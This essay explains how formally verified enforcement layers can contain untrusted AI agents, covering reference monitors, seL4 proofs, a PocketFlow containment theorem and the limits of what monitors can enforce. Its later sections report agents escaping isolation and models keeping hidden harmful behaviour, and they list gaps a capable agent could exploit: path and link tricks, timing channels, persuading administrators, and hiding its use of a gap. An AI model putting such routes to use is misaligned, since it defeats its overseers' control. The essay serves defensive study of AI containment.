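# What Verified Enforcement Guarantees About an Unverified AI Agent, and Where the Guarantee Ends

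## The argument for putting a verified program between an AI agent and the world

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, running in a loop in which it chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names an operation, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message, and gives its inputs. The operations available to the agent are its tools. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model then chooses its next action.

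Every action begins as a request, so a program can inspect the request before anything happens. An enforcement layer is a program that receives each requested action and allows, changes or refuses it. Its policy is the formal rule it applies. Intent is what the people who wrote or approved the policy wanted, which the policy may not match.

Enforcement layers are ordinary software and can be small, which makes it possible to specify exactly what they must do and prove mathematically that they do it on every input. Researchers have now done this for layers that stand in front of AI agents, though nobody knows how to do it for a large language model. Concluding from such a proof that the agent is contained, whatever goes on inside it, requires at least six further premises, most of them about things outside the verified program.

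### Why people want a guarantee that does not depend on the model

Developers usually try to make an agent safe by training its model to behave well, testing it, and monitoring its written reasoning. Moon and Varshney (2026) object in *Containment Verification* that all these methods rest on properties of the model that nobody can formally verify. They cite experiments in which models with a hidden harmful behaviour kept it through standard safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer. Protocols for using a model that may be hostile have lowered the success rate of attacks, but not to zero.

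Outsiders can also manipulate an agent by planting instructions in the web pages, documents and messages it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, reports that persistent attackers keep getting past the defences that developers train into models. It proposes treating the model as an operating system treats a running program, which may request anything while something outside it decides what to allow. That outside check can refuse a forbidden request whether it comes from an attacker, a mistake or a goal of the model's own. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs got around their isolation and broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI systems with no outside attacker directing them.

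Taken to its limit, this attitude leads to the idea of an opaque agent, one whose internal reasoning and future choices people prove nothing and assume nothing about. Moon and Varshney compare the safeguard they want for it to fail-safes in other fields. A reactor's control rods drop by gravity when active control is lost, and a pressure relief valve opens at its threshold whatever caused the pressure. These comparisons make the idea look slightly stronger than it is, because an agent, unlike steam, can search for a way around its safeguard. Their other example, the memory protection in a processor, fits better because it isolates running programs from one another even when one of them is hostile.

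Placing a checker outside the model does not by itself make it provable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier in the same position as an enforcement layer. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. But a classifier learns its decisions from examples, and without an exact statement of which actions it must stop, there is nothing to prove. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same objection to using a second language model as the checker, and adds that clever inputs can fool the second model too. Such checkers may catch things that no written policy covers, but they cannot offer a guarantee over every request an agent could make.

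### The reference monitor

The design is half a century older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of an expert panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the main defence had been a barrier around the machine and its users. A barrier does not help against what Anderson called the malicious user, who already has legitimate access and can run his own programs on the machine. An AI agent with tools is in much the same position.

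Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the principle that something checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and cells that hold the kinds of access allowed, such as reading or writing. The second volume of the study credits the idea to earlier work by Lampson, by Graham and Denning, and by others, and describes the mechanism as a device for the "containment of programs in execution". Any hardware and software that implements the principle has to meet three requirements.

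- **It must always be invoked.** If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **It must be tamper-proof.** A check that the checked program can alter is worthless.
- **It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases. In the second volume Anderson equates this with being capable of proof.

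Anderson applied the requirements to a computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If one counts the operating system itself as the checker, the checker has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. On tampering, Anderson considered it sufficient to note that several penetration exercises had succeeded.

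In the same study, Anderson explained why testing should be supplemented with proof. "Tiger teams", experts whom an organisation asks to break into its own system, can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the security of the system is still unknown. He asked for a proof that an abstract model of the system is secure and that the system as built corresponds to the model. He also listed what the concept leaves out, including the identification of users, physical protection and communications. It assumes hardware that works properly or tolerates faults. This did not worry him much, because experience with large shared systems suggested to him that hardware faults had little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents.

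For agents, the requirement that the monitor always be invoked is called complete mediation, which means every effect the agent has on the world passes through the enforcement layer.

### Specification, refinement and proof

A specification describes mathematically what a program must do, and the implementation is the program that runs. A small enforcement layer illustrates how the two relate. Its only rule is that the agent may send at most one message.

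The specification can be an imaginary machine with two states, "unused" and "used". In "unused", the machine may either allow a request to send and move to "used", or refuse it and stay in "unused". In "used", it refuses every request. The implementation is real code with a counter in memory that starts at 0. On each request, the code allows the send if the counter is 0 and refuses otherwise, then adds one to the counter in either case.

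This code is wrong, although it would pass most tests. An eight-bit counter, for example, runs from 0 to 255 and then returns to 0. The code adds one even when it refuses a request, so after 256 requests the counter is back at 0 and the code allows request 257, letting the agent send a second message. A tester who tried only a hundred requests would not see the error.

Refinement is the relation that excludes such surprises: everything the implementation can do is something its specification allows. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, stated it as follows for seL4, an operating-system kernel whose C code has a machine-checked proof. Write *execution(A, s, as)* for the set of observable states that a system *A* can reach from a starting state *s* by the sequence of steps *as*. An implementation *C* refines a specification *A* when, for every *s* and every *as*,

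*execution(C, s, as) ⊆ execution(A, s, as)*.

In the example, the observable state is the record of decisions so far. For two requests, the specification permits the records allow–refuse, refuse–allow and refuse–refuse, but not allow–allow. The faulty code produces only permitted records up to length 256 but produces a forbidden one at length 257, so it does not refine the specification.

The fix is to add one to the counter only when the code allows a send. The proof that the fixed code is correct uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that the counter is 0 or 1 and equals the number of sends allowed so far. It holds at the start, when both numbers are 0. It also holds after each request, because if the counter is 0, the code allows the send and both numbers become 1, and if the counter is 1, the code refuses and nothing changes. By induction, the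 invariant holds after any number of requests. The proof does not depend on why the agent makes them, so the method suits an opaque agent.

Refinement only limits what can happen, so even a useless layer that refused every request would refine this specification.

Proofs about real software have far too many cases for people to check reliably by hand. In a machine-checked proof, people write the argument in a formal language, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows by the rules of logic. *The Proof*, an account for non-specialists by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, explains that people are good at creating proofs and computers are very good at checking them.

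The guarantee still depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly but that the proof does not cover. For the one-message layer, this includes the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, unless someone has verified that too. The memory must keep the counter's value. The mail program must send exactly one message each time the layer allows a send, and the agent must have no other way to reach the mail program. Moon and Varshney's list for their own verified layer contains the policy, the definitions that connect the abstract model with the program, the assumption that real effects pass through the modelled interface, the proof tool with its compiler, and a small piece of code that hands the agent's actions to the layer. The main attraction of the approach is that the AI model, its prompts and its training are not on the list.

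### A private report and one message to Alice

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a policy language and a partly verified enforcement layer for agents. Their paper, *Agenra*, gives a fuller example in which an agent must send the public fields of a private report to a colleague, Alice, at most once.

The agent has six tools. Read fetches the report, which is labeled Confidential. Sanitize, which is part of the application's own code, selects the report's approved fields. Its output is labeled Public, while the original report stays Confidential. Lookup fetches Alice's record from a designated directory, and Extract takes the address from that record. Send emails a body to a recipient. The last tool reads untrusted outside content, which may contain an attacker's instructions, such as to send the raw report, use a different address or send the email again.

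The policy puts conditions on Send. The body must be Public and must come directly from Sanitize, the recipient must be the address that the designated lookup returned, and there must have been no earlier attempt. The agent refers to each stored result by a name, and the layer fetches the value behind the name itself, so the agent cannot pass off the private report as the summary. The decisions then come out like this:

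| The agent asks to send | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| the public summary to Alice's address | Allow | every condition holds |
| the raw report to Alice | Refuse | the body is Confidential |
| some other public text to Alice | Refuse | Sanitize did not produce it |
| the public summary to another address | Refuse | the lookup did not return that address |
| the summary again, even after a failed attempt | Refuse | the one permission is spent |

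As the last row shows, the layer uses up the permission before the mail tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails, because after an error it may be unclear whether the message went out. So the policy guarantees that Alice is emailed at most once, but she may get nothing.

### Six premises

Suppose the layer has a machine-checked proof that it never lets through a request its policy forbids. This implies "the agent is contained" only if all of the following are also true.

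1. The property that people want is one that a monitor can enforce.
2. The permitted actions, alone and combined, have no forbidden effects.
3. Every effect of the agent passes through the layer, and the software around the layer behaves as the proof assumes.
4. Information leaves only by channels that the model of the system contains.
5. The hardware behaves as modelled.
6. The policy says what people want.

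Each of these premises can fail in the report example while the proof stays valid. Premise 1 fails if people want Alice to receive the summary, because no monitor can ensure that by refusing requests. A check on labels and addresses also cannot detect whether a summary is misleading. Moon and Varshney say their method does not cover truthfulness and similar matters of content.

Premise 2 concerns the gap between an agent's permissions and its authority. Permissions are the actions the agent may perform directly, while authority covers every effect it can bring about, directly or through other programs and people. For example, if Sanitize leaves a confidential field in its output, a permitted Send discloses that field. Shivakumar and colleagues state that changing a label does not remove a secret. The size of the gap depends on the agent's tools. Moon and Varshney note that if a tool runs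 arbitrary commands, the guarantee shrinks to whatever holds for that tool.

Premise 3 requires both complete mediation and surrounding software that runs exactly what the layer checked. Mediation is incomplete if the agent can also reach the network by a route that bypasses the layer. In Agenra, the proofs don't cover the code that translates the policy and calls the tools, so an error there could send the wrong body even after a correct decision.

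The channels in premise 4 are easy to overlook because nothing forbidden appears in the message. For example, when an agent sends a message can depend on the confidential fields it has read. Shivakumar and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee. So do the seL4 proofs of secrecy, which Trustworthy Systems describes as covering storage inside the kernel and leaving timing to measurement.

Anderson was relaxed about premise 5. Trustworthy Systems points out that the correctness predictions for seL4 do not apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes a value in memory. In the one-message layer, a single changed bit in the counter would be enough to permit a second send.

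On premise 6, Trustworthy Systems warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". If the policy omits the condition that the body must come from Sanitize, the layer will enforce the policy correctly and still let the agent send Alice any public text. Shivakumar and colleagues accept that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy.

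### How security proofs have failed before

Murray and colleagues observe that the history of computer security is full of published proofs that later attacks broke. They write that a proof can fail because it is logically invalid, because its assumptions are unrealistic, or because the property it proves is too weak or does not mean what its authors thought it meant.

An invalid proof would undermine the argument's starting claim, that the layer has been verified, but none of the six premises. Machine checking has made this the smallest concern. Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker behind seL4's security proofs, passes every step through a small core, and independent programs can recheck the result, so Murray and colleagues consider errors in the proof itself "a non-issue in practice". Trustworthy Systems likewise advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions.

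Unrealistic assumptions correspond most directly to premise 3, on the surrounding software, and premise 5, on the hardware. Premise 2 also belongs here to the extent that the proof assumes how the tools behave. The proof assumes that Sanitize removes every secret, just as it assumes that memory keeps its contents.

When premise 1 or 6 is false, the property is too weak or has been misunderstood. The same heading covers the rest of premise 2, where each action is harmless but the combination is not, because a theorem about single requests is weaker than one about their joint effects. Premise 4 fails when a secret leaks through a channel missing from the model, and this failure could go under either heading. It can be described as a false assumption, since the proof assumes that the model contains every channel. It can also be described, as Trustworthy Systems does, as a limit on the conclusion,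 since the proof remains valid but covers only the channels in the model. The second description is more exact.

Moon and Varshney make a similar division for agents, without citing this one. They write that a verified layer can fail because the refinement proof fails, because some real effect bypasses the modelled interface, or because the policy does not capture the intended safety property. The proof tool detects only the first of these. Their second category is narrower than the one here, since it counts only effects that go around the layer. They treat timing, side channels and faulty hardware separately, as limits of the formal model.

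They also argue that such a guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because it rests on the match between a specification and deterministic code. They are right about the theorem, since no agent can make a true theorem false. But the guarantee also depends on the theorem's premises, and a more capable agent is more likely to find where they fail, such as a route that bypasses the layer or two permissions that together allow what neither allows alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers the objection that capable agents will defeat whatever confines them by arguing that the incidents so far show security principles badly carried out, not that containment cannot work. That is a fair reading of those incidents, but the people who build the layer still have more to check as agents improve.

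## What a proof says when the agent may do anything

A proof about a program usually assumes something about the program's inputs. No one can justify such an assumption when the inputs come from an opaque agent, so researchers who verify enforcement layers assume only that each input is a well-formed action. They model the agent as able to produce any such action at any point, and they prove that the layer obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions. They call this treatment "havoc", after a command in verification languages that gives a variable an arbitrary value. They call the source of these values an "oracle", though the term doesn't imply any special knowledge here.

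The proof covers arbitrary sequences of actions, which means every possible sequence, including the one a clever attacker would construct. A test that fed the layer random actions would probably never find that one. The proof also covers an agent that adapts. Such an agent may choose its fifth action after seeing the first four answers, but the run still contains a particular sequence of five actions, and the theorem covers it. The same holds if an outsider has manipulated the agent, or if several agents take turns and cooperate. With only ten possible actions, there are 10²⁰ different runs of twenty steps, too many to test, but a proof by induction has to consider each kind of step only once.

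*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) uses another form of the same idea. Its model of the software is deterministic, and everything unpredictable comes from an "oracle trace", a list of answers that the software reads one at a time. Each trace produces exactly one run, so a theorem about all traces is a theorem about all runs. If two agents act at the same moment, the trace also determines which one the software handles first, so the theorems hold for either order. They cover real simultaneous activity only if the deployed software also handles one request at a time.

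### The containment theorem

Moon and Varshney turned havoc into a general theorem about agent frameworks, the software that passes a model's chosen actions to its tools. The theorem relates an implementation, which is a detailed model of the framework's code, to a specification, which is a simpler machine that is easier to reason about. Both are transition systems, meaning each has a set of states, some of them starting states, and a relation that lists the steps it can take.

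A step has four parts: the state *s* before it, the action *a* the agent chose, the event *e* at the boundary with the outside world, and the state *s′* afterwards. A refused action is also a step, but its event is empty and has no outside effect.

The safety policy is a condition on the same four parts. A rule such as "at most one message" depends on the state before the step, which shows whether a message has already gone out, and the state after it, which must record a new one. The action supplies details such as a file's path, and the event shows what happened outside. *Q(s, a, e, s′)* denotes the policy on the implementation, and *P(σ, a, ε, σ′)* denotes the policy on the specification, where σ and σ′ are the specification's states and ε is its event.

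The theorem has two premises. The first is that *P* holds at every step of every run of the specification, whatever actions the agent chooses. The second is that the implementation refines the specification, which requires three conditions.

- **R1.** For every state in which the implementation can start, the specification has a matching starting state.
- **R2.** If the two machines are in matching states and the implementation takes a step on action *a*, the specification can take a step on the same action *a* that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state.
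- **R3.** If two steps match in this way and the specification's step satisfies *P*, the implementation's step satisfies *Q*.

The people who write the proof define what counts as matching. These premises imply that every step of every run of the implementation satisfies *Q*.

The proof takes an arbitrary run of the implementation, with actions *a₀*, *a₁*, *a₂* and so on, and builds a matching run of the specification. R1 gives the specification a matching state to start from. Suppose the two runs match up to step *i*. The implementation takes its next step on action *aᵢ*, and by R2 the specification can take a matching step on *aᵢ*, so the runs still match at step *i* + 1. By induction, they match at every step.

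This construction gives a run of the specification that uses exactly the actions the agent chose. Since *P* holds in every run of the specification, it holds at each step of this one. By R3, *Q* then holds at each step of the implementation's run, regardless of how the agent chose its actions.

The premises also determine which mistakes the proof tool can catch. Suppose the programmers forget to check whether a tool is on the approved list. When the agent requests an unlisted tool, the implementation produces a tool call, but the specification can only produce an empty event. R2 fails, and the proof tool rejects the proof. If the specification has the same mistake, R2 holds but the premise about *P* fails. If the policy also omits the rule, every check succeeds.

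So far the theorem covers only events in a model. To apply it to a deployed system, Moon and Varshney add the corollary that if every effect visible outside the system corresponds to a modelled event, then every such effect satisfies the policy. The corollary follows trivially, but its condition, complete mediation, is hard to meet, and the theorem assumes it without helping to establish it.

### Three rules in PocketFlow

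Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that arranges an agent's work as a graph. Each node does some work and then returns an action, which determines the node that runs next. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to verify the loop that moves from node to node. The verified interface has only four kinds of action. The policy allows reads only inside a workspace folder and calls only to tools on a list, and it limits the number of steps the loop can take.

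As a simplified example, suppose the workspace is the folder /work, the list contains only a tool called "search", and the limit is two steps, one of which the agent has used. The agent has not yet read a file or called a tool. It now makes four requests.

| Request | Event at the boundary | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read /work/notes.txt | File read | One read, inside /work |
| Call the tool "shell" | None | Still no tool calls |
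| Take a step | Step | Two steps used |
| Take another step | None | Still two steps used |

The invariant has three parts: every recorded read is inside the workspace, every recorded tool call is on the list, and the number of steps does not exceed the limit. At the start of a run both records are empty and the count is zero, so all three parts hold. The permitted read adds a path that satisfies the condition, and the refused tool call adds nothing. The permitted step raises the count from one to two, still within the limit, and the refused step leaves it at two. The final Dafny result states that these three conditions hold at every point of every valid run. The argument does not depend on how many times the agent asks for "shell" or in what order it asks for "search".

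The Dafny result requires that the path of any read "starts with" the workspace folder. If this is an ordinary text comparison, it does not establish where the file is, because a path can begin in one folder and lead to another, and a link inside the workspace can point outside it. Whether the agent can read an outside file then depends on how the surrounding software resolves paths. The corollary therefore holds only if every effect has an event and each event describes its effect correctly.

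Moon and Varshney ran their verification procedure four times across two example agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path from node to node. This check happens before deployment, so it doesn't delay the agent's actions. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (pieces of text) per run. Having models write the specifications creates a separate risk that those specifications don't express the intended requirements.

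Dafny then translates the verified code into Python. Moon and Varshney tested the Python code with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The test is useful because the theorem is about the Dafny model, not the running Python.

Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow because it is small. A framework with dozens of kinds of action would need correspondingly more cases in the proof, and they leave open whether the method scales to that size. The checking times are encouraging, but the harder work is still left to people, who have to decide what each new action may do and make sure that its event describes the real effect.

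### The same idea in an operating-system kernel

Operating-system researchers were proving theorems about arbitrary programs well before anyone built agents from language models. A kernel is the part of an operating system that fully controls the hardware, and other programs must go through it to get memory or communicate with one another. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel with as few functions as possible. In 2009 its developers completed a proof of functional correctness, which means that its C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows.

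Gerwin Klein, one of the researchers behind the proof, explained on the project's mailing list that its model allows a program running on top to change any register or memory it can access, in any order and to any extent. The model excludes only changes to memory that the hardware keeps from the program. Klein added that the team has an unpublished proof for ARM processors that no instruction in the official instruction set can do more than the model allows. The theorem therefore applies to programs that nobody has read, including hostile ones.

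The specification also leaves some things open. For example, it does not determine which of several waiting programs runs next, so the kernel's programmers may choose any rule they like. But where the model leaves a user program's behaviour open, the proof has to hold for everything the program could do.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes an executable specification between the abstract specification and the C code. It contains the data structures and algorithms but not the details of C. One proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and another shows that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The step-by-step method is forward simulation, which Moon and Varshney also use. As long as the proof's assumptions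 hold, no program can use a malformed request to crash the kernel or overwrite its memory.

The proof took about 25 person-years, according to Murray and colleagues. As Klein and colleagues point out, it shows only that the developers built the kernel they specified. Further proofs can show that the specification has particular security properties, and the refinement then carries those properties over to the code.

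### Integrity and authority confinement

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proved two such properties. Both concern capabilities, tokens that the kernel stores for a program. Each capability identifies an object, such as a region of memory, and specifies rights to it. A program can use its capabilities but cannot forge new ones.

A running system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so Sewell and colleagues group programs and memory under a few labels, which are the policy's subjects. The policy is a graph whose arrows show the most that each subject may do to another. Integrity means that a subject changes only what the graph allows it to change. Authority confinement means that no subject's rights grow beyond what the graph allows. Despite its name, authority confinement limits a subject's permissions, not its authority in the wider sense.

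Murray and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a graph of two subjects, here called Library and Agent. Library may send notifications to Agent, and Agent may read Library's memory. Each has full rights over itself, and neither has any other rights. The three theorems rule out different things in this graph.

| Theorem | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | A malformed request from Agent makes the kernel do something outside its specification | Anything the specification allows, even if it is insecure |
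| Integrity | Agent changes something in Library, directly or through a kernel call | Agent reads Library, and Library notifies Agent |
| Authority confinement | Agent acquires the right to write to Library, or Library the right to read Agent | Each subject uses the rights it already has |

Integrity on its own covers a single kernel call. If the system's rights are within the graph when the call begins, the changes the call makes are within the graph too. Agent might still gain a right to write to Library during one call and use it in the next. Authority confinement excludes this, because if the system's rights are within the graph before a call, they are still within it afterwards. Integrity therefore applies to the next call as well and, by induction, to any number of calls.

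The theorems apply to a subject only if, among other conditions, the graph does not give it complete control over another subject. Subjects that can pass capabilities to each other must also share a label, so they count as one subject in the theorems. "All user programs" therefore means any code inside a subject that meets these conditions. A subject with more power than the conditions allow needs a proof about its own code.

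Sewell and colleagues show why this matters with a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks and must keep information from flowing between them. An untrusted copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code, does the routing. A small manager program, which needs access to both networks, removes the old router and starts a fresh one whenever the user switches. The theorems limit what the router can change, however it behaves, but they do not apply to the manager, which its developers have to verify separately. Reasoning about a whole run therefore requires the theorems while the router is active and the manager's own proof when the manager acts.

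An AI agent behind an enforcement layer fits the same design, with the agent as the router and the layer as the manager. seL4 can keep the agent from altering the layer's memory, which is Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof. But the layer must hold the powers it withholds from the agent, so the kernel's theorems cannot show that the layer uses them properly. Showing that requires a proof like the one for PocketFlow.

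The integrity and confinement proofs took only about ten person-months, largely because Sewell and colleagues could work on the abstract specification and rely on refinement to extend the result to the C code. They found no violation of integrity that required a change to seL4. During an earlier proof, the team had found a few access-control violations in the specification, connected with rights that made little sense, and had removed those rights. A proof that the code matched the old specification would not have revealed these violations. Murray and colleagues later added a theorem about secrecy that builds on both results.

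### Which versions of seL4 have the proofs

A proof covers a particular configuration of seL4 for a particular processor, so the theorems do not apply to every copy. *Verified Configurations*, an undated seL4 status page, lists the following:

| Configuration | Functional correctness of the C code | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM, Sabre Lite board | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit ARM, i.MX8MM board | Proved | Not listed |
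| 32-bit ARM with support for virtual machines, two boards | Proved | Not listed |
| 64-bit ARM, Jetson TX2 board | Proved | In progress |
| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive board | Proved, except an optimised path for messages | Proved |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, without the optimised path | Not listed |
| Extended real-time version, on ARM and RISC-V | In progress, complete at the design level | Not listed |

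The Sabre Lite configuration has the most complete set of proofs, which also cover secrecy, the translation from C to machine code, and the initial set-up of user programs. The RISC-V configuration also has the secrecy proof. The status page does not mention a machine-code proof for RISC-V, but Heiser (2021) announced one in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also includes it.

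Someone confining an agent on an ordinary server will most likely use a 64-bit x86 or ARM processor. For both, the page lists a finished proof of functional correctness but no finished proof of integrity. Servers also have many processor cores, and seL4's description of its proofs lists the multicore version as unverified. The kernel may still enforce integrity on those machines, but an operator could not cite the theorem for them.

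### Do better models weaken the guarantee?

Moon and Varshney correctly describe their theorem's guarantee as "invariant to model capability" over the modelled boundary. Test results lack this invariance, because a layer that withstood last year's model may not withstand a model that tries things last year's didn't try.

In a deployed system, a more capable agent is more likely to find a gap in the theorem's assumptions, but its ability usually has no influence on whether a gap exists. As a rough model,

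*chance of a breach = chance that a gap exists × chance that the agent finds and uses it*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that some gap exists. If a weak agent would find it one time in fifty, the chance of a breach is 0.1%. If a much stronger agent would almost always find it, the chance is close to 5%. The risk grows almost fiftyfold even though the theorem and the software stay the same, but it cannot exceed 5%, however capable the agent becomes. This ceiling is an advantage over safety training and monitoring, which a better model may defeat even when they work as designed. But how low the ceiling is depends on how confident people can be in the assumptions, and nobody has measured that 5% for a real system.

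The ceiling also holds only if the agent cannot create new gaps. An agent might persuade an administrator to add a tool to the approved list, or write faulty code for a later version of the layer. More capable models would probably be better at both. A more persuasive model can also do more harm with a message that the policy permits.

The history of seL4 suggests where gaps are likely. seL4's description of its proofs reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including code that relied on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. This is the project's own account, but the pattern is what we would expect if the theorem is sound and people have to establish its assumptions by ordinary means. Gerwin Klein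 gives the example of Meltdown, a processor flaw that let programs read memory the hardware was supposed to protect. The flaw existed before anyone knew of it, and the model of arbitrary programs did not include it.

Moon and Varshney reply that a more capable AI cannot defeat a verified layer through the modelled actions. It could exploit gaps instead, but they say these gaps have an audit trail and a way to repair them that greater capability does not affect. They also recommend narrow interfaces, sandboxing, and careful review of the small amount of code that turns the model's output into actions.

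This is a good answer to the worry that containment has to be redesigned for each new model. Engineers can write down the assumptions, examine them one at a time, and permanently close any gap they learn of, which they can't do with a disposition hidden in a model's weights. But the claim that capability does not affect repair is too strong. A capable agent may find a gap before the engineers do, or hide that it has used one. Closing a gap also can't undo some breaches, including two on Moon and Varshney's own list of the most serious threats: irreversible financial actions and the theft of a model's weights.

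## Which properties a monitor can and cannot enforce

Moon and Varshney's containment theorem applies to any policy that people can write as a condition on single steps. Much of what people want from an agent can't be written that way, so premise 1, that a monitor can enforce the desired property, is a real restriction. A monitor is any program that watches another program's actions as they happen and can intervene, so every enforcement layer is a monitor. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly what monitors can do.

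### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of acceptable runs.

A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in *P*. One example is "The agent never emails anyone after reading the private report." A run violates this rule as soon as the agent sends a forbidden email, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

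A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Formally, *L* is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that puts the whole run in *L*. "Alice eventually receives the summary" is an example. However long the agent has delayed, it could still send the summary next, so no finite record proves a violation.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent sends exactly one message" combines the safety property "at most one message" with the liveness property "at least one message". In general, the safety part consists of the runs in which success remains possible at every finite point, and the liveness part consists of the runs that either succeed or break the safety part. This second set is always a liveness property because any finite beginning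 either can still lead to success or has already broken the safety part. The one-message layer can guarantee that the agent sends at most one message, but whether a message is sent at all depends on the agent.

### What a monitor can do by refusing

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor that watches a single run and stops the program when it is about to break the policy can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes one run, so the policy has to judge each run on its own. The monitor cannot predict later steps, and the program might end at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a run pass through an unacceptable stage even if a later step might repair it. The monitor also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these three constraints is a safety property.

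One of Schneider's example policies forbids sending after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it rejects every send. In another example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing, and so can an agent.

Enforcement layers for agents usually refuse a request and let the agent continue instead of stopping it. According to Schneider, letting monitors do this in addition to stopping the agent does not enlarge the set of policies they can enforce.

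A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. "The agent acknowledges every alarm within ten minutes" is a safety property, since the bad thing has happened once ten minutes pass without an acknowledgement. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit is ten actions instead, the monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the agent before it reaches the limit, though the alarm may still go unanswered.

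### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave monitors two more powers: suppressing an action the program requests and inserting one it did not request. They require such a monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions it outputs always obey the policy, and transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the policy comes out unchanged, or at least equivalent.

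Suppose an agent must follow every change to a customer database with an entry in an audit log. This is not a safety property, because the agent's next action can supply the missing entry. A monitor that can only block actions would have to block the change, even if the agent was about to write the entry. A monitor that can suppress actions can hold the change back and report to the agent that it succeeded. It releases the change and the entry together once the agent tries to write the entry, so a change without an entry never reaches the database.

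This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, for which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. In an acceptable run, the monitor can therefore repeatedly release the actions it holds. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. The rule "the agent eventually closes every file it opens" is not a renewal property. An agent that always opens the next file before closing the last one obeys this rule, but its files are never all closed at once, so the monitor would hold back its actions forever.

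The theorem also requires that the property allow the agent to do nothing. "An agent that does anything must eventually write an audit entry" meets this condition, but "Alice eventually receives the summary" does not. The monitors in this model only react to requests, so they cannot act if the agent is idle. A layer with a timer could email Alice itself, but someone would still have to write the summary.

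A monitor that holds an action back must also make it appear to the program that the action happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot do this with an email if the program is waiting for the reply. Nor can it let the email go out and then undo it after seeing how the program uses the reply. This is a serious limit for agents, since a model usually reads the result of one tool call before choosing the next. A monitor can hold back database changes much more easily than searches, purchases or messages.

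### What a monitor can work out in time

A monitor is a program, and no program can solve certain problems in general. The best known is the halting problem, which is deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that it is just as hard to predict whether an arbitrary program will ever overwrite the part of a disk that starts the computer. A monitor can prevent the overwrite without predicting it, by waiting until the program is about to write there and then blocking the write, which is why monitoring suits an opaque agent well.

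A monitor must decide whether each finite run is acceptable, which limits it to policies that computer scientists call co-recursively enumerable. A program can find any violation of such a policy in finite time, but may search forever if there is none. Hamlen and colleagues showed that real monitors cannot enforce some of these policies.

A monitor may be unable to enforce a policy because its own response would break it. For example, a monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce the rule that the program must write a log entry before it stops. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could also cause the damage the policy was meant to prevent.

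The other reason is that a monitor may detect a violation too late. In one of their examples, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. The policy allows a program to signal that it has finished only if it will never use the resource again. Deciding whether an arbitrary program will do so is as hard as the halting problem. The monitor can detect a later use, but by then the service may have lent the resource to another program. If the resource is a password, designers can avoid the problem by keeping it inside the enforcement layer, which can then block any later use.

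### Secrecy is not a property of single runs

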